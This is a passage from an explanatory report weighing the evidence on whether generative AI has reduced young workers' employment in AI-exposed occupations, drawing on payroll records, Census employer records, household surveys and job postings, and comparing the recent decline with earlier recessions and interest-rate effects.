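In the update's sample, about 44% of women work in the most exposed quintile, compared with 32% of men. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in that quintile has shrunk by 4.5% a year for women and 2.5% a year for men since ChatGPT's release. But employment growth in the least exposed quintile has also been weaker for young women than for young men, so the gap in annual growth between the two quintiles is similar for both sexes, at 5 to 6 percentage points.

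Over the latest year, the gap in employment growth between exposed and least exposed occupations was smaller, at about 4 percentage points for young men and 2 for young women. The gap shrank for women because their employment in the least exposed occupations, which had been growing, fell 3.6%. Their employment in exposed occupations fell 5.4%, faster than before.

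## US government employer records and two earlier recessions

Unlike ADP's records, the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators draw on reports from nearly all American employers and are publicly available. They also show young workers falling behind older ones since 2022 in industries exposed to AI. But they cover the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 too, when young workers in the same industries fell behind by about as much, long before language models could have contributed.

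### What goes into the indicators

The indicators are published summaries of the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics database, which uses wage reports that employers file with their states for unemployment insurance. State unemployment insurance laws cover about 96% of civilian wage and salary workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Records Program*. A typical report contains a worker's name, Social Security number and wages. It usually lacks the job title, hours and place of work, as Brookings notes in *States are innovating on labor market data. The feds could, too*, and it also lacks the worker's age. Pelletier and Romich (2025), in *Supplementing state employment records with demographic data*, explain that the Census Bureau adds demographic details from its surveys and other government records. The indicators are published with a lag of about three quarters.

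The Bureau infers hires and separations from pay records. If an employer paid someone in one quarter but not the next, that counts as a separation. If it paid someone it hadn't paid the quarter before, that counts as a hire. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Employment History Files* describes corrections to this rule. A firm that gets a new tax number after a restructuring would seem to lose all its staff and hire them again, so the Bureau links the old and new numbers. Outside Minnesota, companies with several sites don't report who works where, so a statistical model assigns each worker to a site, favouring large sites and those near the worker's home. Because one company's sites can belong to different industries, the model puts some workers in the wrong industry.

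The missing job titles matter most for research on AI. A few states now ask employers for each worker's occupation, but Brookings reports that some employers enter the same code for their whole staff. Researchers therefore estimate each industry's AI exposure by averaging the exposure of its occupations, weighted by each occupation's share of the industry's workers. They also work state by state, because the national file splits the economy only into broad sectors, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *National QWI (NQWI) Data*. The unit of study is one industry in one state, such as software publishing in Texas.

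These data can't show which occupations within an industry lost jobs. If an industry is classed as exposed to AI, everyone who works in it counts as exposed, while a programmer at a hospital may not. Suppose half of an industry's young staff are programmers and half are technicians and cleaners. A 20% fall in the number of programmers alone would appear as a 10% fall for the industry's young staff, and so would a 20% fall in the number of technicians and cleaners alone.

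### Fewer hires and a smaller workforce

The Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses these records to follow workers aged 22 to 24. In the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, their employment fell by a statistically adjusted 12% in the most exposed fifth of industry-state cells but stayed about level in less exposed industries. Tucker's figure is therefore closer to an actual loss of jobs than ADP's 19% gap, which includes growth in other occupations. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the raw patterns in the two sources as broadly consistent.

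Tucker attributes most of the fall to hiring. The number of young people hired in exposed industries dropped soon after ChatGPT's release and stayed down. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but that does not necessarily mean more young people were being hired. The rate is hires divided by employment, so it rises when employment shrinks, even if the number of hires stays the same.

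A hypothetical industry employs 1,000 young workers. Each quarter, a fifth of them leave or grow too old for the group, and the industry hires 200 replacements, a hiring rate of 20%. It then permanently cuts hiring to 160 a quarter, and the rate drops to 16% in the first quarter. As employment falls, fewer people leave each quarter. By the tenth quarter, the industry has about 830 young workers and a hiring rate of 19%. Employment settles at 800, where 160 hires replace 160 leavers. The hiring rate is then back at 20%, even though the industry still hires 40 fewer young workers each quarter than it did before the cut.

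In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Meng and Chen of New York University rebuilt Tucker's hiring statistics from the public files. In the year to early 2025, exposed industries hired 18% fewer young workers than they would have if their hiring had kept pace with that of other industries since 2022, counting only hires still employed when the quarter ended. Their hiring rate was down only 6% on the same comparison. Departures from existing jobs were down about 15% because these industries employed fewer young people, while the rate of departure had barely changed. Meng and Chen's rates differ slightly from Tucker's because they divide by employment at the start of the quarter, while Tucker divides by the average over the quarter.

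Earnings moved less than employment. Tucker finds that young workers' earnings grew slightly more slowly in exposed industries than in others. Meng and Chen find a similar pattern among young new hires who stayed for at least a full quarter. Between the year to September 2022 and 2023–25, their average monthly earnings rose about 1% in exposed industries and 5% elsewhere. Older hires showed a smaller gap in the same direction, but the difference between the two age groups' gaps is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most wage records don't include hours, so it is unclear how much of this reflects lower hourly pay and how much reflects shorter hours.

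Tucker has since tried to work around the missing job titles. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) score each college major's exposure to AI by the occupations its recent graduates usually enter, then follow the employment and earnings of each graduating class. They report that among new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. This method bases exposure on a person's training instead of their employer's industry. It does not remove the confounders, since a slump in technology hiring for any reason would hurt computing graduates first.

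### The timing and the interest-rate estimate

Tucker separates jobs that employers added from hires that replaced someone who had left. Both fell abruptly for young workers when ChatGPT was released, compared with older workers in the same industries. The speed of the drop is the most suggestive part of Tucker's evidence, because a gradual trend towards fewer beginners would not produce a sudden break. It is also the most puzzling, because few firms were using AI even in September 2023, when the Census Bureau first asked about it. If AI caused the immediate drop, some employers must have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Otherwise, something else happened at about the same time. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that postings for the most exposed occupations had already peaked in the spring of 2022.

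Some of the change also seems to have begun earlier. Tucker's triple-difference estimates show employment, hiring and separation trends shifting around the start of the pandemic in 2020. Tucker suggests two possible reasons, the spread of remote work and rising education among workers in exposed occupations. Rising education could leave fewer 22-year-olds in these jobs, even if employers turned none away, because people who study longer start work later. Neither reason explains a sudden fall in replacement hiring at the end of 2022, so the evidence is consistent with a gradual change that began around 2020 and an additional shock in late 2022.

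To estimate the effect of interest rates, Tucker first measured how employment, hiring and separations in each industry group had responded to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Industries with high AI exposure were no more sensitive than others on average. Tucker then added up the effects of the unexpected changes through 2023 and found that they could account for up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline by mid-2025. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) gives Tucker's unrounded estimate of the decline as 12.4%, so a quarter would be about 3 percentage points. Tucker found no evidence that the policy changes could explain the rapid drop in hires.

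"Up to a quarter" is an upper figure for the effect of policy surprises only. It leaves out rate rises that everyone expected, even if they discouraged hiring. In their own test, Meng and Chen ranked industries by how strongly their employment had reacted to policy surprises between 2000 and 2019. When they dropped the most sensitive fifth of industries, the fall among young workers in exposed industries did not shrink. This is evidence against interest rates as the cause only if the ranking identified the industries most sensitive to them, and it may not have. The supposedly sensitive industries lost only about 3% of employment relative to the rest in 2023–24, a difference that could be chance, and Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot rule out interest rates.

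### The same comparison in 2001 and 2008–09

Meng and Chen's main contribution is to apply the same calculation to three episodes. They rank industries by the GPT-4 ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, using May 2022 staffing, and treat the top fifth, weighted by employment, as exposed in every episode. They compare workers aged 22 to 24 with workers aged 35 to 44 in the 21 states whose records go back far enough. For each episode they measure the change from a base year to a single quarter a little over three years later: from 2000 to early 2004, from 2007 to early 2011, and from the year ending in September 2022 to late 2025.

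The table gives the changes in logarithms, which can be subtracted from one another directly. A change of −0.143 is a fall of about 13%.

| Change in log employment | 2001 episode | 2008–09 episode | Recent episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, exposed industries | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young workers, other industries | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older workers, exposed industries | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
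| Older workers, other industries | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

For the 2008–09 episode, the calculation is:

young workers: −0.259 − (−0.090) = −0.169

older workers: −0.077 − (−0.101) = +0.024

triple difference: −0.169 − 0.024 = −0.193

The three triple differences correspond to shortfalls of about 15%, 18% and 16%. Their standard errors are around 0.04, so the differences between them are well within statistical noise. Using all available states leaves the recent figure at −0.168.

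The four components are less alike. Employment of older workers in exposed industries fell by about 7% in each of the earlier episodes. In the recent episode it rose by about 2%, although that rise is too small to distinguish from no change. Employment of older workers in other industries also fell in the earlier episodes and rose in the recent one. This suggests that the contrast arose because the earlier episodes were general recessions and the recent one was not, rather than because AI led employers to keep experienced staff and stop needing beginners. Compared with workers of the same age in other industries, older workers in exposed industries did somewhat worse after 2022 than in either recession.

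The recent episode stands out because young workers in exposed industries lost jobs while employment around them was growing. To see how rare that is, Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019, leaving out the quarters of the 2007–09 recession. The middle 95% of the results ran from −0.084 to +0.083, and the recent −0.178 is far outside that range. The windows overlap heavily, so they amount to only a handful of separate tests, but they give no sign that a shortfall this large is normal outside recessions.

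The recessions show that a triple difference of this size can arise without AI. The exposure score mostly picks out office industries, where young workers' employment has twice before fallen relative to older workers' when hiring slumped. Because similar gaps appeared in 2004 and 2011, the recent gap alone is not enough to establish an effect of AI. The small difference between the recent −0.178 and the −0.168 of the 2001 episode doesn't measure AI's share either, because a recession produced the earlier figure and there was no general recession this time. Something else reduced young workers' employment in these industries by about as much as a recession would. AI may have contributed, and so may higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

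The historical comparison applies 2022 staffing patterns to the industries of 2000, whose employees did different work. It therefore shows what happened to young workers in the same industries, but only roughly what happened to those in jobs with similar tasks.

### Exposed industries and their neighbours

Meng and Chen also tested whether the recent result could be a coincidence. They randomly reassigned the "exposed" label among industries 999 times and recalculated the triple difference each time. Only one random assignment gave a result as large as the real one (p = 0.002), so the result is unlikely to be a coincidence.

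That test is easy to pass because a handful of sectors dominate the most exposed fifth of industries, as Tucker also notes. If one of those sectors had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI, young workers in exposed industries would do worse, and the decline would look like an effect of AI. Meng and Chen therefore shuffled the labels again, this time only among industries in the same broad sector. Of the 999 shuffled assignments, 120 produced a result at least as strong as the real one, and the p-value rose to 0.121. Within a sector, the industries with the highest exposure scores have not done clearly worse than the others.

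This points towards causes that act on whole sectors, such as a slump in technology hiring. AI could be one of them, since an accounting firm and a law firm can both use a language model, regardless of which has the higher score. The test that shuffles labels within sectors is also weak by design. In a sector with five industries, four of them exposed, there are only five ways to assign the labels, and each leaves at least three of the four exposed industries labelled as before, so the shuffled results resemble the real one whatever its cause. Meng and Chen therefore do not treat the change in p-value as a measure of how much sectors explain.

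Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* finds that higher exposure goes with fewer young hires and lower young employment across most sectors. This is some evidence that the technology slump is not the full explanation, since if it were, the relationship should be hard to find outside technology. Both results can be true, because the relationship may have the same sign in most sectors and still be too weak to distinguish from chance when researchers compare only neighbours.

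### How hires and separations add up

Economists have argued over whether young workers lost ground because firms hired fewer of them or because more of them left. Both flows enter the same sum:

employment next quarter = employment this quarter + hires − separations + remainder

The remainder covers people who age into or out of the group and small differences in definition. Meng and Chen found that the split between hires and separations depends on how one treats very short jobs. A student who starts in April and leaves in June counts as both a hire and a separation, even though the job doesn't change employment at the end of the quarter. The next table divides the recent triple difference both ways.

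| Contribution to the recent triple difference | All jobs | Without jobs that began and ended in the same quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | −0.046 | −0.148 |
| Separations | −0.191 | −0.089 |
| Remainder | +0.059 | +0.059 |
| Total | −0.178 | −0.178 |

Separations account for four fifths of the net flow when all jobs are included, but hires account for more than three fifths when very short jobs are left out. Tucker's count of hires leaves out the short jobs, which is one reason Tucker names hiring as the main cause. That count seems more useful for studying who gets a start in a career, because a job of a few weeks is seldom the start of one. The figures for separations are measured against the usual rates of 2017–19 and against the other three groups, so they can be negative even when fewer young people left, if departures fell by more in the other groups.

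By this measure, the recent episode closely resembles the one after 2001, when hires contributed −0.143 and separations −0.087. In 2008–09, separations contributed more than hires (−0.115 compared with −0.030). The dot-com bust, which hit technology and business services hardest, may be a better parallel than the 2008–09 recession.

By mid-2025, hiring of young workers in exposed industries had fallen relative to other industries, but hiring of older workers had fallen by about the same proportion. The triple difference for hires, which compares these two relative declines, was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.020. An equal proportional cut in hiring still reduces young workers' employment more, because their numbers depend more on new hires.

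This fits a general hiring freeze in exposed industries better than the idea that AI replaces only beginners. It doesn't show why those industries froze hiring. AI could still be a cause, because firms that can use it to grow without new staff would hire fewer people of every age. The result also appears to conflict with Tucker's finding that replacement hiring of young workers diverged from that of older workers in late 2022. But Meng and Chen count all hires that last to the end of the quarter, so their total could mask a change limited to replacement hiring.

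Meng and Chen also looked for signs that workplace rules protect older staff. The relative loss among young workers was larger in parts of the economy with union membership above 4.9% (−0.227) than in the rest (−0.163), as one would expect if seniority rules make newcomers bear more of the adjustment. But 4.9% is a low threshold, and the loss was almost exactly the same in states with laws that weaken unions as in other states. They chose these comparisons, like most of their historical ones, after seeing their main results, so the findings are better treated as suggestions for further research than as tests.

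### The household-survey check

The employer records don't list occupations, so Meng and Chen ran a parallel comparison in the Current Population Survey, which does. It uses occupations instead of industries and compares workers aged 22 to 25 with those aged 30 to 49. From November 2022 to June 2025, the triple difference was −0.018, indistinguishable from zero. From July 2025 to September 2026, it was −0.127, or about −12%.

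The gap's late appearance in the survey does not necessarily contradict the employer records. The survey's sample is so small that it could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.113 or more over the earlier period. In the employer records, the gap averaged 0.076 from early 2023 to mid-2025, which the survey could easily have missed, and 0.156 in the second half of 2025. In both sources, the change also appears mainly among the youngest workers. The survey estimate shrinks to −0.084 for people in their late twenties and to zero for those aged 30 to 34.

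The survey's components show a milder change than the employer records do. Since 2022, the survey's estimate of young workers' employment in exposed occupations has hardly changed (+0.002), while their employment in other occupations grew (+0.079). Older workers' employment grew faster in exposed occupations (+0.086) than elsewhere (+0.036). The gap of −0.127 therefore comes entirely from growth that young workers in exposed occupations missed, not from a loss of existing jobs. Repeating ADP's headline comparison in the survey, with the two most exposed quintiles against the other three, gives a gap of 13%. The margin of error runs from 4% to 23%, which includes ADP's 19%.

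The survey result is fragile, however. The late triple difference shrinks to −0.076 and is no longer distinguishable from zero when a measure of observed AI use replaces GPT-4's ratings. The estimates from employer records are similar under either measure. Meng and Chen also weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally, regardless of how many people it contained. The estimate from employer records stayed large, at −0.162, while the survey estimate shrank to −0.020. Apparently, either small occupations do not share the pattern or the survey includes too few young people in them to show it.

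Finally, Meng and Chen tested how much the groups would have to diverge for other reasons before the survey result lost statistical significance. With annual data, a divergence about 7% as large as the biggest one before ChatGPT's release would be enough. With half-yearly data, the result is not significant even assuming no such divergence. The survey therefore only weakly supports the employer records, and the evidence for a recession-sized loss among young workers in exposed industries comes mainly from those records.

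## Household surveys of young Americans

Household surveys can show whether the pattern in ADP's payroll records holds for the whole country. The surveys also show employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations falling behind, but up to 2024 the gap was much smaller than in ADP's records. Economists who use the surveys disagree about whether AI exposure is linked to unemployment.

### How precise the surveys are

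The Current Population Survey covers about 60,000 households a month. Interviewers contact each household for four months in a row, skip the next eight, and return for four more. Because the same people answer in successive months, researchers can see who has found or left a job.

A sample of this size measures national unemployment well, but it includes few people from any narrow group. Since 2021 it has included between 23 and 48 software developers aged 22 to 25 in a given month, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues. With 35 respondents, the standard error of the estimated total is roughly 1 ÷ √35, or 17%. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or about a third in either direction. Monthly estimates for such groups often jump by 20% or more, although actual employment is very unlikely to change that fast.

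Surveying 35 developers a month produces 420 interviews a year, but because of repeat interviews, these cover only about 120 different people. Averaging over 12 months therefore still leaves a margin of error of around 18%. To reduce it, researchers combine many occupations into a few exposure groups. Even then, Meng and Chen's survey comparison could reliably detect only gaps of about 11% or more in the period up to mid-2025.

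The American Community Survey is far larger, sampling about 3.5 million addresses a year, so it is a better check on ADP's figures. But its results come out only once a year, after a long delay.

### The American Community Survey and ADP

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's records with the American Community Survey. For workers aged 22 to 25, they took employment growth from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed quintile and subtracted growth in the least exposed quintile. The difference was −0.022 in the survey, or about −2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to +0.011. In ADP's records, averaged to match the survey's annual figures, it was −0.132. ADP's figure is far outside the survey's interval, so sampling error in the survey probably doesn't explain the gap.

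The next table breaks the comparison down by sector. The figures are percentage changes in young workers' employment from 2022 to 2024, and each gap is in percentage points.

| Sector | Survey: least exposed | Survey: most exposed | Survey: gap | ADP: least exposed | ADP: most exposed | ADP: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | +13.3 | −8.0 | −21.3 | +17.0 | −6.1 | −23.1 |
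| Goods-producing | −3.5 | +2.2 | +5.7 | +11.3 | +7.5 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −0.6 | −5.5 | −4.9 | +15.1 | +4.1 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | −11.9 | +12.6 | +24.5 | +14.6 | +7.3 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | +7.4 | +6.0 | −1.5 | +12.5 | +4.5 | −8.0 |

In professional, information and financial services, the survey and ADP's records agree closely. In other sectors, they differ mainly on the least exposed workers. Employment of these workers grew by 11% to 17% in every sector at ADP's client firms, but fell in three of the five sectors in the survey. The most exposed young workers did better in ADP's records than in the survey in three of the five sectors. ADP's larger gap between the two groups is therefore due more to rapid growth in the least exposed jobs, such as cleaning and warehouse work, than to deeper losses in the most exposed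 jobs.

This difference could have several causes. ADP's sample contains only full-time employees, but limiting the survey to similar workers barely changes the survey's gap (−0.019). The mix of sectors matters more. Professional, information and financial services account for 34% of young employment in ADP's sample and 22% in the survey. Replacing one source's sector shares with the other's changes the average gap by roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on which source's sector gaps are used, so the sector mix could account for up to about two fifths of the discrepancy.

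Changes in the survey's weights may account for another fifth. Each respondent represents a certain number of people, and the Census Bureau revised those numbers for 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration. The revision mostly affected people who live in someone else's household. They make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed. The average weight of the least exposed workers fell by more, which would understate their employment growth. Counting respondents without weights widens the survey's gap from −0.022 to −0.047. That count is also imperfect, since it depends on who happens to respond, but the Bureau advises against comparing totals across these years.

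The remaining difference may come from ADP's fixed panel of mostly larger, surviving firms. Their growth in the least exposed jobs may have come partly at the expense of firms outside the panel. The paper warns against applying ADP's magnitudes to the whole economy. Its comparison also ends in 2024, while ADP's gap between the top and bottom quintiles had reached about −0.205 by mid-2026. Meng and Chen's estimate from the smaller monthly survey suggests that a sizeable national gap opened after mid-2025, but the estimate is fragile.

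### Hiring into exposed occupations

The monthly survey is more useful for showing how young workers' employment fell. Atkinson and Yamco used it at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas for *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (2026). They divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure, each with a third of all workers in 2024, and compared people aged 20 to 24 with those aged 25 to 55. To reduce noise, they averaged every series over 12 months.

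The employment share of young workers in the most exposed group fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025, a relative decline of about 5%. Employment in the other age and exposure groups held roughly steady or rose. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so even if the whole decline had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national unemployment rate by just 0.1 percentage point.

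Atkinson and Yamco then looked at who was entering and leaving work. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to become unemployed. Unemployed people's chances of finding work had fallen by similar amounts at all levels of exposure. Results differed by exposure among people entering from outside the labour force, such as students. The share of young entrants who found work in their first month held steady only for the least exposed occupations. For the most exposed, it fell by more than 3 percentage points from its peak in November 2023.

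In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic reached a similar result with a different measure. They scored each occupation by the share of its work that people already do with Claude, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person. Computer programmers scored highest, at 75%. The study compares the quarter of workers in the highest-scoring occupations to the 30% in occupations that scored zero, including cooks and bartenders.

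Each month, a stable share of about 2% of people aged 22 to 25 started a new job in the zero-score occupations. The rate for the highest-scoring occupations began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release, hiring into those occupations was 14% lower than in 2022, which was "just barely statistically significant". Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

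This matches ADP's records, where the gap also came from hiring, but the result is barely significant and adds only modest support. Survey respondents may also describe the same job differently from one month to the next, which looks like a job change. The young people who did not enter exposed occupations may have stayed in other jobs or gone back to school.

### Unemployment in exposed occupations

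The evidence on unemployment is less consistent. Massenkoff and McCrory found no significant change in the unemployment gap between the two groups of workers, and a flat rate for young workers in exposed occupations. They estimate that their method would detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point but could miss a smaller one. That is enough to rule out a white-collar slump on the scale of the 2007–09 recession, which would have raised the exposed group's rate from 3% to 6%.

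*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a later study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reports that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. According to Kaymak, people in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs but aren't losing jobs faster.

That seems to contradict Atkinson and Yamco, who found no such difference in job finding among the unemployed. Timing may explain part of this, since their data end in September 2025 and Kaymak published in November 2026. The studies also appear to sort people differently. The Current Population Survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, not the job they want, so a computing graduate who last worked in a café and can't find a programming job counts as an unemployed café worker. Atkinson and Yamco avoid that classification because of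 this problem. Kaymak's result seems to concern people who had already worked in exposed occupations rather than graduates looking for a first job.

Researchers at Yale University's Budget Lab looked at the whole workforce. They reasoned in an article for Brookings that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the mix of occupations should be shifting unusually fast. One measure of such a shift is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the earlier mix. The lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than in the past, and that it had begun to speed up before AI came into wide use. It also found no visible relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The lab's update of October 14, 2026 again found no clear employment signal, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI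 as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

This is good evidence against mass displacement, but a test of the whole workforce could easily miss a problem confined to entry-level workers. In ADP's sample, workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed quintiles made up about 4% of all workers in November 2022. An 11% fall in their employment would shift the overall mix by less than half a percentage point.

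### Graduates and other young workers

In May 2026, the ABC News report *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) put the unemployment rate of recent college graduates at 5.6%. The rate for all workers was 4.2% in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers*, 2026) and 4.0% in November (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, 2026). Between April 2023 and December 2025, unemployment rose by 3.5 percentage points among people aged 18 to 24 and by 0.6 points among those aged 25 to 64 (St. Louis Fed, *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, 2026).

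Graduate unemployment is seasonal, so a spring figure is a poor guide to how a graduating class will fare. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find that unemployment rates in June, July and August are nearly 2 percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They looked at the summer of 2026, when they thought workplace use of AI might first be common enough to affect new graduates. They studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education.

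Unemployment in this group did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. The official rate excludes graduates who want a job but have not been looking for one. When Fairlie and Wu included them, the rate was nearly 2 percentage points higher, but it still did not increase significantly in 2026.

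Their comparison covers only the previous four years, so it tests for a new deterioration in 2026. If AI had already reduced graduate hiring in 2024 and 2025, the baseline would include those years and the test would understate the effect. Averages for all graduates can also hide losses in particular majors, such as the losses reported in *Graduating into Disruption*, and unemployment rates don't capture moves into lower-paid work.

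The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, also compares young people with and without degrees in its article series *Class of 2026*. It defines young graduates as people aged 22 to 27 with only a four-year degree. Their occupations average 1.00 on an index that combines six measures of AI exposure, compared with −0.61 for young people without degrees. Yet unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the past two to three years. EPI argues that if AI were responsible, graduates should have done worse.

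This counts against AI as the main cause of rising youth unemployment. It is a weaker test of whether AI has had any effect, because the two groups could have been affected by different causes. Weak hiring in shops and restaurants, for example, could have hurt non-graduates more. The split by education also doesn't match the split by exposure very well. ADP's records show employment falling among young clerks and bank tellers and rising among young manual workers, but all of these workers could be in EPI's non-graduate group.

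### The low-hire, low-fire explanation

If AI isn't the main cause, the leading alternative is a general fall in hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which employers keep their staff but recruit few new people. People looking for a first job are more exposed than those already in work because they depend on new vacancies. Since April 2023, the share of new college graduates in work has fallen by 3.2 percentage points, although layoffs have remained low and employment among people aged 25 to 64 has changed little.

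The government's survey of employers confirms that hiring is slow. EPI's *Class of 2026* reports that employers made about 44 hires a month for every 1,000 jobs in the year to spring 2022, but 33 in the year to March 2026. Hiring was last that low in 2013 and 2014, when the labour market was still recovering from the 2007–09 recession. Separations also fell, from about 40 to 33 per 1,000 jobs, largely because fewer people quit. That leaves firms with fewer vacancies to fill, so young people lose openings even if no employer has decided to stop hiring beginners.

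EPI also finds that since 2023, hiring has fallen less in the industries that employ many young graduates than in the economy as a whole, and has fallen most in leisure and hospitality. The information sector, which includes software publishing, lost 8.5% of its jobs but employs only 2.3% of young graduates. A wider group of high-technology industries employs about 10% of them and has shrunk by 0.7%. EPI concludes that graduates find it hard to get started because hiring is slow everywhere, not because of a structural change such as AI.

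The employer survey does not record workers' ages, however, and broad industry totals can hide changes in entry-level employment. Employment in professional and business services fell only 1.8% between 2023 and 2026. But in the American Community Survey, young workers' employment in professional, information and financial services fell 8% between 2022 and 2024 in the most exposed occupations, while it rose 13% in the least exposed.

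A general slump explains why young people have done worse than older ones, and why those without degrees have also struggled. It is less clear whether a slump explains the gap between exposed and other occupations. Atkinson and Yamco looked at earlier business cycles and concluded that the recent fall in entry to exposed occupations was not typical of a downturn. But Meng and Chen found similar gaps in employer records after two earlier recessions, which suggests that slow hiring alone could produce a substantial gap.

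### Demand for AI jobs as a cause of youth unemployment

In its work on labour supply and demand, the St. Louis Fed reports that rising demand for AI jobs accounted for about 45% of the fall in the employment rate of people aged 18 to 24 between April 2023 and December 2025, and for a third of the rise in their unemployment. It attributes most of the overall deterioration to weak hiring.

The authors, Rodgers and Kassens, started with individual records from the Current Population Survey and estimated how young people's chances of having a job varied with conditions in their state. They considered five factors: total job openings, openings for AI jobs, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's employment in the federal government. An opening counted as an AI job if the advertisement asked for skills such as machine learning or generative AI. The calculation has the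 form:

factor's contribution = estimated effect of the factor × change in the factor

Suppose, with invented numbers, that youth unemployment is 0.8 percentage points higher for each additional percentage point in AI jobs' share of advertisements. If that share rises by 1.5 points, the method attributes 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points of unemployment to AI jobs. That is about a third of the actual rise in youth unemployment.

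The published results for two groups of new entrants to the labour market are below, in percentage points.

| Factor | Recent graduates: share in work | Recent graduates: unemployment | No more than high school: unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total job openings | −2.64 | +2.20 | +1.23 |
| AI job openings | −0.79 | +1.68 | +0.21 |
| Manufacturing contraction | +2.22 | −1.60 | −0.64 |
| Foreign-born population | +0.14 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
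| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Sum of the five | −1.06 | +2.18 | +0.74 |
| Actual change | −3.23 | +1.98 | +0.19 |

The five factors together come close to the actual rise in graduate unemployment, but only because a large negative contribution from manufacturing offsets the others. Taken literally, the estimates mean that the loss of factory jobs reduced unemployment among recent graduates by 1.6 points and raised the share in work by 2.2 points, which seems implausible. More likely, manufacturing declined at the same time as something else that helped graduates, and the manufacturing estimate includes that effect. The estimate for AI jobs could be wrong for the same reason. The five factors also predict only about a third of the fall in the share of graduates in work.

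The AI factor is based on advertisements for workers with AI skills, such as machine-learning engineers. These advertisements don't show that employers use AI in place of beginners, and the St. Louis Fed acknowledges that its measure does not capture automation. Its explanation is that employers now expect more skills from entry-level applicants, but the calculation doesn't test this. States where AI jobs grew quickly may also have had more technology firms that were recovering from overhiring. The results are therefore evidence of a correlation between AI job advertisements and youth unemployment, but they don't support the claim that AI caused a third of the rise.

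The larger share attributed to the business cycle is uncertain too. Total job openings fall when demand is weak, but they would also fall if firms used AI to get more work done with their existing staff. In that case, the method would attribute an effect of AI to the business cycle.

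## Job postings and the interest-rate rises of 2022

Employers usually advertise a job some time before anyone starts in it, so job postings can show when hiring began to slow. Postings for AI-exposed occupations in the United States began to fall in the spring of 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release and just as the Federal Reserve started to raise interest rates. Some economists conclude that the rate rises explain most of what has happened to young workers in these occupations.

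### The peak in spring 2022

Two economists at Google, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), make the fullest version of this argument in *Looking for the Ladder*. Google sells AI to businesses, so it has an interest in the answer. They analysed more than 238 million job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. The postings came from Lightcast, which collects job advertisements from over 220,000 websites and removes duplicates. They sorted occupations into quintiles of AI exposure using the GPT-4 ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, as the Stanford payroll study does.

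Vacancies in the most exposed quintile peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. In ADP's payroll records, young workers' employment in exposed occupations started to fall around November. Iscenko and Curto Millet see this as the delayed result of the fall in vacancies, since a firm that stops hiring shrinks only as people leave.

They also argue that firms could not have adopted AI fast enough to cause the decline. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had already happened. If AI was responsible, firms must have decided within about six months that a chatbot could do junior work, built it into their systems, secured their data and changed their staffing. But OpenAI did not let firms build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023, and did not launch a version with security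 assurances for companies until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of firms with at least 250 employees told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and fewer than 10% planned to do so within six months.

The Census Bureau's question was narrow then, so these figures understate adoption. The argument is still persuasive for the first year after ChatGPT's release. It is weaker in assuming that firms must use AI before it can affect their hiring. A manager who expects AI to take over some of the work can leave a post empty without buying any software. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* quotes a Federal Reserve report from early 2026 in which an IT services firm "paused hiring plans as it considered using AI instead".

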